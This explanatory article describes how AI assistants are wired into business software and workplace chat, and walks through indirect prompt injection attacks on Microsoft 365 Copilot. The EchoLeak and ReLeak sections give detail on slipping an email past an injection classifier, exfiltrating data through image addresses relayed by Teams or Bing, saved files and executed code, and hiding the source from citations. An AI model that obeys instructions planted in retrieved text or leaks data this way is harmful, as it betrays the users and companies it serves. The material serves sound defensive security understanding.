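# AI assistants inside business software and workplace chat: how they are connected and how they can be attacked

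## What is an AI assistant inside business software, and how can text attack it?

An AI assistant in business software is a large language model that a software maker has built into a product people already use for work. Examples include Joule in SAP's programs for accounts, purchasing and payroll; Agentforce in Salesforce's software for customer records; Now Assist from ServiceNow, which is best known for support tickets; and Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word, Outlook and Teams. Employees ask these assistants questions in ordinary sentences, either from a panel in the application itself (the host application) or from a workplace chat program such as Teams or Slack. Some assistants only answer. Others carry out several steps by themselves, such as changing a record and then emailing the customer about it, and people usually call these agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging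 Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user, but adds that the term has no settled definition.

A public chatbot answers from its model's training, the web and whatever the user pastes in. An assistant in business software may run on much the same model, but it can also look up the company's own contracts, emails and customer records, using the access rights of the employee who is asking. A good part of that material comes from outsiders, who may be suppliers, customers, job applicants or anyone else with the company's email address. Microsoft sells assistants both with and without access to company data. It notes that users can call up the organisation's files, emails and chats in Microsoft 365 Copilot but not in Copilot Chat.

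### From the question to the answer

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, "What did we agree with this supplier?" The model alone cannot answer, because its training did not cover this company's deal with the supplier. So the system first looks up documents that seem relevant and adds them to what the model will read, a step called retrieval. Microsoft calls basing an answer on real material "grounding", and lists emails, files, chats, meetings and customer accounts among the sources Copilot can use.

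The typed question goes first to a controlling program between the application and the model, which TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 Copilot features and architecture explained* calls the orchestrator. The orchestrator fetches content through Microsoft Graph, the interface by which programs reach a customer's emails, files and calendars. It also sets the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. For the supplier question, the fetched content might include the signed contract, four emails from the supplier's sales representative, the notes of a meeting, and a chat in which two colleagues complain about delivery dates. Copilot sends the question and this content to the model together. The model produces an answer, and then, according to Microsoft, Copilot makes further lookups and runs security, compliance and privacy checks before the text appears on the screen.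 The employee sees the question and the answer, but not which emails the search picked or what else was in them, unless they go through the citations afterwards.

The search stays inside the company's tenant, its separate area in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft limits every lookup to what the signed-in employee may open. Security people call this delegated permissions, meaning that the assistant may read and do whatever its user may read and do. A buyer who cannot open the payroll folder cannot get salaries out of Copilot either. The rule protects much less against outsiders. An attacker who manages to steer the assistant does not need an account at the company, because the assistant already reads with the buyer's rights, and a buyer can usually read a great deal.

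### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the question, the contract and the sales representative's emails one after another as a single text. All it does is predict what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues from this that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside a model, only a next token.

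That title's comparison is with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname to the database separately so that it never runs the surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, which is why David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever completely fix their vulnerability to injected instructions.

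Developers wrap each stretch of text in labels that give its role, such as whether it came from the system's maker, the user, or a tool that fetched a document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason inside the models. They trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. The training material was neutral web text in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When the researchers took text phrased like a user's request and labelled it as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's, so style had outweighed the label.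 Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Such measurements require access to a model's internals, so they come from models with published weights and are weaker evidence about the commercial models behind most business assistants.

### Instructions from a stranger

Suppose one of the four emails contains, below the delivery dates, a passage addressed to any AI system that might process it. If the model follows that passage as though the buyer had typed it, the sender has carried out an indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea a few months after the launch of ChatGPT and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Until then, they pointed out, people had assumed that the user wrote the prompt.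 Retrieval made that assumption false, because anyone who could place text where the model was likely to retrieve it could now prompt the model too.

Besides email, the text can arrive in web pages, shared documents, plain text files or data that tools return (Microsoft, 2025). The sender can also hide it from human readers, for instance by colouring it white on a white page. Microsoft (2026) cites a case in which the text was in a calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini took in as context while answering an innocuous question.

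In an indirect attack, the user is the victim. The buyer has asked an honest question, so a filter that screens only what employees type will not flag it. Most people first picture a different kind of misuse, in which the user is the attacker and tries to talk a chatbot into something its maker has forbidden. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this jailbreaking and wants the two terms kept apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse them tend to dismiss prompt injection, because they think a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor is the vendor's problem.

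Security engineers have long called a component in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for them to be fooled occasionally.

Some recent models are fooled much less often than earlier ones. Willison reports a public challenge of June 2026 in which 6,000 emailed attempts failed to get a secret out of an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. He also reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against newer models in its coding agent. A more skilled attacker might still succeed, and neither test covered the business assistants named above.

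### How the data gets out

To steal data, an attacker who has injected a passage must also get the data out of the company to a place where they can read it, which is called exfiltration. Microsoft describes several routes. The model can put an image into its answer whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text. When the employee's browser requests the image to display it, the request delivers the text to the attacker. A link can carry data in the same way, but the employee has to click it. An assistant with tools may also be able to post or send the data directly.

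An attack that uses the image route can be zero-click, meaning that it works without the victim opening or clicking anything the attacker sent. The victim may still need to do something else. In the supplier case, the buyer never opens the poisoned mail but does have to ask the assistant a question that brings it up. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, allowed this kind of attack.

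### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the three conditions for such a theft the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, it can receive text that an attacker controls, and it can communicate externally. In this account, a system that meets all three conditions is vulnerable to data theft, whatever instructions its maker has added to the prompt.

The supplier question combines all three, even though no one has been careless. The private data are the contract, the internal notes and whatever else the buyer can open, perhaps including a rival supplier's prices. The untrusted text is the sales representative's email. The way out is any image or link in the answer that points to an outside server.

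One way to prevent the leak is to remove the private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a switch that cuts it off from work content, so the buyer could turn off that access and paste in only the supplier's mail. The hostile passage would still reach the model, but the model could reveal only what the supplier wrote. A second way is to remove outsiders' text by letting the system retrieve only documents that the company's own staff wrote. This keeps the passage out, but it also excludes the supplier's mails and the supplier's half of the contract, which makes it hard to answer questions about what the two parties agreed. A third way is to block the routes out by showing answers as plain text, without outside images or live links, and preventing the assistant from sending messages. The model may still follow the instructions in the passage and collect the rival's prices, but they would appear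 on the screen of a buyer who was already entitled to see them.

The third cut affects the user least, and Willison considers it generally the easiest to make. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests and reached ordinary accounts in June 2026. The cut is still hard to make, because every image, link or call to another service is a possible way out, and a designer has to find them all.

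Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) presents much the same analysis, using a hypothetical assistant that manages an inbox. In the example, a spam email makes the assistant steal sensitive data. Meta describes three ways to prevent this: admitting mail only from trusted senders, removing the sensitive data, or having a person check each draft before it is sent. The third is weaker than stopping the assistant from sending data out at all, because it relies on the person's judgment, and Meta warns that users sometimes approve warnings blindly.

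### What the trifecta leaves out

The trifecta covers only data theft, which Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls its one problem. Suppose the passage in the supplier's mail makes the assistant report that the company accepted a 6% price increase in March. The buyer believes this and approves the invoice. No data has left the company, so blocking the ways to send data out would not have prevented the attack. In a help text that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that an injection in a file can still affect the accuracy of a response in Lockdown Mode. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV to make a recruiter's screening system approve it, which also involves no data theft.

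The other omission is harmful actions. An agent with permission to edit supplier records could change a supplier's bank account number. Microsoft points out that an agent able to send mail could send phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

Meta's rule partly addresses this by widening the third condition from communicating externally to changing anything. It allows an unsupervised agent to meet at most two of the three conditions within a session. The rule therefore covers the altered bank details but not the false price increase, because Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule does not address. How serious such misinformation is depends on what the reader uses the answer for.

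### How to read a CVE number and a severity score

Many flaws of this kind have a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. The number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-32711, the number for EchoLeak. These numbers mainly help customers, journalists and software makers confirm that they are talking about the same flaw. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the catalogue entry for EchoLeak. The entry describes the flaw in one sentence about "command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and does not indicate that the attack began with an email.

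A severity score usually comes with the number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) runs from 0 to 10, and its current versions rate 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The base score combines the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly confidentiality suffers. It leaves out how many organisations run the product and whether anyone is attacking it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD)'s explanation of its scoring, states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. It also says that the database's staff assume the worst case when a software maker withholds details, and that they give a flaw with no published details a 10.0.

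Two competent bodies can therefore score the same flaw differently. INCIBE rates EchoLeak 9.3, critical, while the National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, high, a figure reproduced in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The copy of the record at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after publication, that lists exploitation as "none". The GCVE copy also marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning it runs only on Microsoft's machines. Customers had no patch to install, and the record gives no version number they could use to check that they had received the fix.

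## How are assistants connected to business applications, Teams and Slack?

Everything the buyer needed for the supplier question was already in Microsoft's cloud, but the purchase order itself is often in SAP or a similar system. That system has its own accounts and its own rules about who may see which order, and an assistant can reach the order only if someone has built a connection. There are four common ways to connect an assistant to a business application. The application's maker can build an assistant into the application's own screen, or another product can display a panel over that screen. Employees can also reach the assistant through Teams or Slack, or one assistant can pass the question to another. A large company may well use all four at once.

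### An assistant in the application's own screen

SAP embeds its assistant, Joule, in its own products, according to *Exploring Joule's Technical Architecture*, an SAP lesson for the consultants who install Joule. The employee types into a panel in the application and reads the answer there. The software behind the panel runs in SAP's cloud.

When someone opens Joule, it sends them to SAP Cloud Identity Services, SAP's central login system, which often forwards them to the company's usual login system. According to an SAP architecture guide, Joule then receives an access token (digitally signed text that later requests include instead of a password) and looks up the employee's roles to determine which of its functions they may use. One function might look up purchase orders.

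If the employee asks about an order, Joule exchanges its token for a second one that the purchasing application accepts, and calls the application in the employee's name. The application applies the same rules as if the employee had opened the order by hand. A question therefore has to pass two checks, one for the function and one for the data. An SAP support article describes a failed check in Signavio, SAP's software for mapping business processes. Joule answered some general questions but returned an authorisation error for anything that needed the company's own data, because the user was missing from a required group.

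The scheme depends on every product recognising the same person. All the SAP products that share one Joule must use the same identity tenant, and each employee needs the same "Global User ID" in all of them. This shared identity matters more as Joule spreads beyond single applications. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports the general release of Joule Work, a version for any device or browser. SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, described it as one place to get work done across all of a customer's SAP systems and beyond.

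### A panel laid over the screen

WalkMe, which SAP bought in 2024, began as software that guides people through unfamiliar screens with pop-up instructions, and has since gained AI features. A company installs it as a browser extension or by adding a short script to the application's pages. Either way, the code runs in the employee's browser, on top of a page that may come from SAP, Salesforce or the company's own programmers.

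Unlike Joule, an overlay gets its data from the page. Its script can read the purchase order there, along with whatever else the page contains, without requesting it from the application. The script can also press buttons without an account of its own, because the employee has logged in and the application generally treats the script's clicks as the employee's.

If the overlay uses a language model, it normally sends the page text from the browser to a server that the overlay's maker runs or rents, then shows the answer in a panel over the page. The application's maker may not be involved. The page text sent to the server can include text that an outsider placed there.

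### The path of a message from Teams

ServiceNow's *Now Virtual Agent* app lets staff order a replacement laptop or deal with a routine HR request without leaving Teams. Teams only carries and displays the conversation. The answers come from a bot that runs on servers outside Teams.

In a one-to-one chat, such a bot receives whatever the employee writes to it. In a group chat or channel, according to Microsoft, it has access only to messages that mention it directly.

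Teams passes the message to the Azure AI Bot Service, a Microsoft service that connects chat platforms with bots. The service puts the message into an "activity", which contains the text and identifies the sender, recipient and platform. It then sends the activity to the bot's endpoint, the web address the bot's maker entered when registering the bot with Microsoft.

Anyone can send requests to that address, so the bot has to verify that each one came from Microsoft. Genuine requests carry a signed token, and Microsoft lists seven requirements for accepting it. Among other things, the token must come from the bot service, name this bot as its recipient, still be valid, and have a signature that matches one of Microsoft's published keys. Microsoft warns that a bot that skips any of these checks could reveal its own token.

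These checks establish which service delivered the message, but not what the employee may do in ServiceNow. To determine that, the application has to match the sender's chat identity to one of its own accounts, which is called account linking. ServiceNow's app works only for people who have an active ServiceNow account. A mistake in account linking can let one person act as another.

*Deploying an Agentic Service to Microsoft 365 Copilot with Delegated OBO Access* (JamesN, 2026) explains how a company can offer its own agent inside Copilot and have it act with the employee's identity. After Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, signs the employee in, a small gateway program receives a token for the employee and exchanges it for one that works only with the company's agent. The agent can exchange that token for a third, which lets it use another service, such as a database, with the employee's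 rights. This is called an on-behalf-of (OBO) exchange, and no service along the way sees the employee's password.

The gateway may also forward the employee's name in a separate field, which is useful for logs. JamesN warns against using that field to decide who is asking. The agent should take the identity from a token it has verified itself, even if the network already blocks outsiders from reaching the agent. It should also refuse anyone who tries to open another user's conversation.

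The assistant then looks up the employee's laptop or opens a repair ticket, and the model writes a reply. The bot sends this reply to the bot service as a new request, with a token that proves the bot's identity, and the service delivers the reply to the chat. The bot answers the original request with only an acknowledgement, which on most platforms has to arrive within 15 seconds.

Microsoft stopped handling support tickets at the end of 2025 for the toolkit described in its older documents, and now recommends a successor. In JamesN's April 2026 guide, messages still travel through the bot service to a registered endpoint.

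### What Slack adds to the question

When someone messages an app in Slack, Slack sends the app a signed request, and the app's toolkit can verify the signature, as AI SDK's *Slackbot Agent Guide* explains. Slack provides the interface and the developer chooses the language model, according to Slack's *Agents & Assistants*. If the app needs an account in another system, Slack's *Developing an agent* suggests greeting new users with a sign-in button.

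The same guide shows that a chat integration can read more than the typed question. An app can have Slack report what the user has open, such as a channel, a thread or a list. It can also fetch earlier messages from a thread and add some of them to the model's prompt. Other people may have written all of those messages, but the sign-in identifies only one participant.

The app replies in the conversation, either with a finished message or by streaming the text as the model produces it.

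### A purchase order, from Teams to SAP and back

SAP and Microsoft have linked their assistants so that each can call the other. *SAP + Microsoft 365* (ssanjay27, Zhu and Ruehle, 2026) announced in January that the link was generally available. It stays off until a customer activates it, according to an SAP training page.

Suppose the buyer asks in Teams who still has to approve purchase order 4500012345. MichaelShea, a product expert at SAP, has written a setup guide for the link. Together with SAP's and Microsoft's descriptions of their login and bot systems, it gives roughly this route:

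| Where the text is | What happens there | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, or Copilot inside Teams | The buyer types the question to Joule | Entra ID has signed the buyer in |
| Microsoft's bot service | It forwards the message to SAP's Teams bot | The bot verifies the service's token |
| SAP's Teams bot | It passes the question to Joule | An administrator has approved the bot and given the connection the right to use Joule as the signed-in user |
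| Joule and its language model | Joule selects a function that can look up orders | SAP Cloud Identity Services accepts the Entra ID login and matches it to an SAP identity; Joule checks the buyer's roles |
| SAP's Destination Service | It carries Joule's call to the purchasing application | It exchanges the buyer's token for one that the application accepts |
| The purchasing application, such as S/4HANA | It finds the order and returns the details | It applies its own rules on what this buyer may see |
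| Joule, the bot and the bot service again | The answer goes back to the chat, with a label showing that it came from Joule | The bot proves its own identity to the bot service |

The buyer sees at most one login, but administrators must first configure both companies' systems to trust each other. MichaelShea points out that one Entra ID tenant can serve only one Joule environment, so a company can't connect its test and live versions to the same tenant. The guide recommends a separate Microsoft 365 tenant for testing.

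The checks in the table cover who is asking or which program is calling, but none of them covers what the text says. If the supplier has put a passage into a comment on the order, and the lookup returns comments, the passage reaches Joule's model even when every token is valid. Joule may also be able to act on it, since SAP's listing for the Teams app includes creating, updating and deleting business data as possible functions, depending on the SAP product behind it.

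Users can also reach Copilot through Joule. In Microsoft's example, a finance manager reviewing a purchase order in SAP asks Joule whether any recent emails or Teams messages matter for the approval. Joule sends the question to Copilot, which can draw on email, Teams and the company's stored files, and the answer appears in SAP. This requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, but asking Joule from Microsoft 365 does not.

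For an attacker who can only send email, I would count this direction as the more useful of the two.

Before the link, the sales representative's email could reach only an assistant in Microsoft 365. With the link, its contents can appear on the screen where the buyer approves the order, where they look like background to that decision.

Microsoft is now moving the link to Work IQ, a layer that gives Copilot and other agents more information about an organisation's people, documents and work. Microsoft's *SAP on Azure Product Announcements Summary* (2026) describes Work IQ as respecting users' permissions. Those permissions cover any mail addressed to the buyer.

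### Agents from other makers

SAP and Microsoft jointly built the link between Joule and Copilot. SAP is also building the Agent Gateway, a general entry point for other companies' agents. It uses Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another.

SAP's *Agent Identity* gives the example of an outside purchasing agent checking an order's status. The agent has its own identity, which SAP stores in the same directory as employee identities. It logs in with this identity, and a gateway checks whether it is allowed to contact SAP's procurement agent before forwarding the request. The outside agent never receives credentials for the system that holds the order.

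Whose permissions apply is less clear here. When a user asks Joule to reconcile last month's invoices, SAP's design restricts each agent to what both its own permitted scope and the user's access allow. The example of the outside purchasing agent mentions only the agent's identity. If no employee's identity comes with the request, only the limits on the agent protect the data, so someone has to set them narrowly enough.

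Accounts of the gateway's status in late 2026 differ. Herzig told reporters at the end of October that it provided "full interoperability" with outside agents. But Microsoft wrote in a summary published four days before Tredger's article that selected customers were still testing the A2A connection. SAP had also scheduled one of the permission checks, the one between an agent and the tools it calls, for release in the second half of the year.

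### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is ready-made software that lets an assistant use another system. Some connectors copy that system's content into a search index in advance, and others fetch it when someone asks. Microsoft's SAP OData Connector, for example, gives agents and small business apps access to SAP data through a standard web interface.

Connecting three assistants to ten business systems could take thirty connectors if each pair has its own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces this to thirteen pieces of software, with one client for each assistant and one server for each system. An MCP server gives the assistant a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language and a specification of the input it needs.

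SAP's guide to connecting Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, describes how a call works. The buyer asks such an agent about the purchase order. The agent compares the question with the tool descriptions and selects the tool that looks up orders. On first use, the buyer must sign in, which gives the agent a token to act for them. SAP's MCP Gateway validates the token, applies limits such as a maximum request rate, and forwards the call. The SAP system then enforces the buyer's existing permissions and returns a result. The model reads the result, then writes the answer in Teams or Copilot.

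The model also reads two texts that the buyer didn't type, the tool's description and its result. Whoever writes the description influences which tool the model picks. For this reason, SAP advises developers to word descriptions precisely, though its concern is accuracy rather than attack. The result may include text written by a supplier or a customer.

A tool connected through MCP can run with either the buyer's permissions or those of a service account. SAP's design uses the buyer's permissions, and the guide recommends this "wherever the scenario allows". A service account has the same rights whoever is asking, so a junior employee could use the assistant to see an order that the application would not show them, unless the developer had added a separate check.

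SAP recommends starting with read-only tools and adding approvals and other changes later, but the technology does not require this order. According to Microsoft (2026), companies without Joule can already use MCP servers to let agents read, write and update data in SAP's core business systems. SAP says MCP suits a call to a single SAP function, while A2A is for handing a whole task to a specialised agent.

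One agent can use many of these tools together. SAP's guide gives the example of an agent that handles a sales order, a travel booking and an outside logistics service in a single process. A company that connects an agent to its customer records, then to a mailbox open to the public, and later to a tool for sending messages has assembled Willison's lethal trifecta. Each connection may have looked reasonable to the person who approved it, and perhaps no one considered the three together.

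### How widely companies use them

Company figures for 2026 only partly show how widely these assistants are used. Microsoft reported in November that "hundreds of customers have shown interest" in the link between Joule and Copilot, which could mean anything from a sales call to daily use. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. This growth rate covers only one way of paying for Copilot and doesn't show how many employees use it.

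Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported a much larger figure, 150 million monthly users in October 2025. This older figure covers all of Microsoft's Copilots and agents, including GitHub Copilot, which is for programmers.

The building materials company Cemex used Copilot Studio to make an HR assistant for 800 employees. According to Microsoft's October summary, the assistant connects Teams, ServiceNow and SAP's personnel software SuccessFactors.

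## How can an unread email make an assistant leak company data?

A real attack has worked much like the hostile supplier email. In January 2025, Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that it could steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email, which the employee never had to open. It named the attack EchoLeak. Aim Labs was the research arm of Aim Security, a firm that sold protection for AI systems. It disclosed the attack on 11 June 2025, having withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's same-day report, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). On 3 December 2026 the same team, by then called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot, named ReLeak, that also begin with an unread email.

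Most of what outsiders know about EchoLeak comes from the team at Aim that found it. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written by the team's head. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, goes through the same steps but relies heavily on Aim's publication, so it does not independently confirm Ravia's account.

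### EchoLeak: the mail arrives and waits

Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Aim's email could come from any address. Microsoft had trained a program called a classifier to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reached the model. Aim's email got past the classifier because it was worded like ordinary office instructions to its recipient. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of training material, since good collections of real injections are rare and an injection can cover any subject in any tone or language. Legitimate business email also contains many instructions, such as a request to send the latest contract, so a classifier that blocked everything resembling an instruction would block much of the email Copilot is supposed to read.

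The mail then had no effect until someone asked Copilot a question that caused it to be retrieved. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. They do the same to the question and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest. A short mail about delivery dates would therefore be retrieved mainly when somebody asked about deliveries. Aim instead sent a long mail that covered many everyday office subjects. These systems usually cut a long text into pieces and give each piece its own embedding, so one mail could match many different questions.

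The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked internally but assumed it worked something like this. In their test, Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no figure for how often.

### The model applies a stranger's instructions to company data

Suppose the buyer's question about the supplier brings up such an email. The model follows the instructions in the passage and picks out the most sensitive item it can find. According to Ravia, this could be anything in the model's context, meaning all the text it has been given, including the earlier conversation, whatever Copilot had fetched from mailboxes, files and Teams chats, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

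Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia accepts that this is a kind of indirect prompt injection. It is also an example of the confused deputy problem.

Ravia argues for a separate term by analogy with an older flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Some of these overflows happen in a region of memory called the stack. Ravia argues that giving these their own name helped engineers develop a specific defence, a marker value next to the vulnerable memory that shows when something has overwritten it. Ravia hopes a separate term will help in a similar way with AI assistants. A guard that watched for outside text reaching into internal data would not have to recognise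 hostile wording.

Aim developed and promoted such a guard, and attacks are harder to distinguish from legitimate emails than the comparison suggests. An honest supplier might write, "Please check this invoice against clause 4 of our contract." That email also connects outside text with inside data, and the buyer may want Copilot to do what the supplier asks. Ravia's definition separates the two cases by the user's explicit consent, but a buyer who types "What did we agree with this supplier?" has neither explicitly given nor refused it.

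### The browser delivers the data

The attacker still has to get the stolen data out of the company. As Reddy and Gujral point out, Copilot could not send mail by itself, but it could write a web address into its answer. The researchers first tried a link with the data inside the address. Copilot removed links to outside sites before the user saw its answers, but its formatting notation allows more than one way to write a link, and the removal step did not recognise all of them. A link got through, although the employee would still have had to click it.

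The browser requests an image's address automatically, so any data in the address is sent without a click. The gap in the link removal also let image addresses through. At this stage, the page's content security policy stopped the attack. The policy lists the servers from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser did not send the request.

Ravia reproduces the list, which has 29 different entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. The researchers searched those services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal websites, could do this, but only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found a Teams address that did it without requiring the employee to accept an invitation.

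The Teams address mattered because the policy covers only the servers that the browser itself contacts. The browser requested the image from Teams, which was on the policy's list of allowed servers. The request included the attacker's address with the stolen text attached, and a Teams server sent the text to the attacker when it fetched that address. Reddy and Gujral identify the Teams function that did this as one for producing previews, which involves contacting other people's servers. By allowing Teams, Microsoft had in effect also allowed every server that Teams could contact on a stranger's behalf.

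Security engineers call this kind of trick server-side request forgery and knew about it long before AI assistants existed. The Next Web describes EchoLeak and two later Copilot flaws as a pattern in which prompt injection makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again. In EchoLeak, an outsider could not exploit the old flaw without a way to put an address into Copilot's answers, which the prompt injection provided.

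The employee had little chance of noticing the attack. Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, but the researchers got it to omit the email, so checking the citations would not have revealed it. Reddy and Gujral compare what the employee would have seen to a broken image. Anyone monitoring the company's network would have seen a browser contacting Teams, which is routine in such companies.

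### What Microsoft repaired in 2025

According to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the report. Microsoft said that customers did not need to act and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft is best placed to know, because the outgoing requests passed through its servers, but neither account explains how it checked.

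The public catalogue entry for EchoLeak does not describe what the fix changed. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also report, with less certainty, new options for keeping Copilot from using outside correspondence in some contexts, which would address the cause more directly.

In Ravia's view, before the fix, no administrator's setting or change in employees' behaviour could have protected a Copilot that read company mail from the attack. A company could always have blocked Copilot's access to its mail, but that would have made Copilot much less useful.

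### ReLeak: three new exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented the new attacks for Cato AI Labs. Cato Networks, which sells network and AI security, had bought Aim Security in September 2025. Other Copilot flaws had become public in the meantime. Microsoft disclosed one in a May advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), from the security firm Varonis, described another, which allowed data theft with one click.

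All three ReLeak attacks start the way EchoLeak did. An email arrives, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of them. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not carry out direct instructions from an email, but it could still follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The EchoLeak email got through in a similar way almost two years earlier.

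The attacks differ in how the data leaves:

- Copilot puts the data into an image address in its answer. The browser loads the image automatically, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, passes the request on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contains a link with the data inside it. Microsoft's own background processing of saved files then follows the link.
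- Copilot runs program code that sends the data directly to an outside server.

With the saved file, the data left after the conversation ended. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat, although nobody had opened the file. An employee who noticed something odd in the answer and closed the window would not have stopped the leak. A stricter image policy would not have helped either, because the leak did not involve the employee's browser.

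Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each repair to its exit, which allows a comparison with EchoLeak:

| Attack | Where Copilot put the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image address in the answer | A Teams server | May 2025 |
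| ReLeak, by image (CVE-2026-124115) | An image address in the answer | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, by saved file (CVE-2026-124132) | A link in a file in OneDrive or SharePoint | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, by code (CVE-2026-78501) | A request made by a program | Copilot's environment for running code | 17 September 2026 |

In every row, the connection to the attacker came from a system that Microsoft runs. A customer's firewall sits between the customer's own computers and the internet, so that connection would not have passed through it. For the same reason, Microsoft had to make the fixes, and customers had nothing to install.

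Microsoft closed the image exit, the one most like EchoLeak, last. The repair took between 87 and 109 days, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent that finding. The code exit took between 28 and 50 days, perhaps because it was easier to fix or because Microsoft considered it more urgent. Microsoft rated the code flaw critical under its own system. The flaw's CVSS score is 8.6, which counts as high on that scale, and Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that it was raised from 7.4. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws, and Faisal notes that their catalogue entries were still marked "reserved", meaning that the numbers had been assigned but the records had not yet been published.

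Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published. Cato's statement is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Cato cannot see the logs of Bing or of Microsoft's file processing. In the introduction, Faisal attributes the statement that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but in the article itself he attributes it only to Cato. He does report from Microsoft's advisory that customers don't need to take any action.

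### How accurate is "zero-click"?

An employee who never asks Copilot anything is safe from EchoLeak and from all three ReLeak attacks. Reddy and Gujral list among their assumptions that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* accurately qualified the label with "(almost)", while SiliconANGLE wrote that EchoLeak could have worked "without any user interaction".

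The term "zero-click" comes from attacks on phones, where the arrival of a message can be enough to take over the device. With Copilot, the attacker has to wait for the user to ask a question and cannot choose it. If the buyer asks only about the canteen menu that week, Copilot may not retrieve the email, or the documents it fetches with the email may contain little worth stealing. The danger to a particular employee on a particular day is therefore lower than if the attack were certain to work on delivery. This matters much less over several months and a few thousand employees, since the attacker can write to many people and needs only one useful question.

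The label is fair in another respect, because the victim does not open an attachment, follow a link or approve a permission. Companies train staff to avoid those mistakes, but that training does not help here because the employee only uses Copilot for its intended purpose. Ravia describes this more carefully than the headlines do, saying that the attack does not rely on "specific user behavior".

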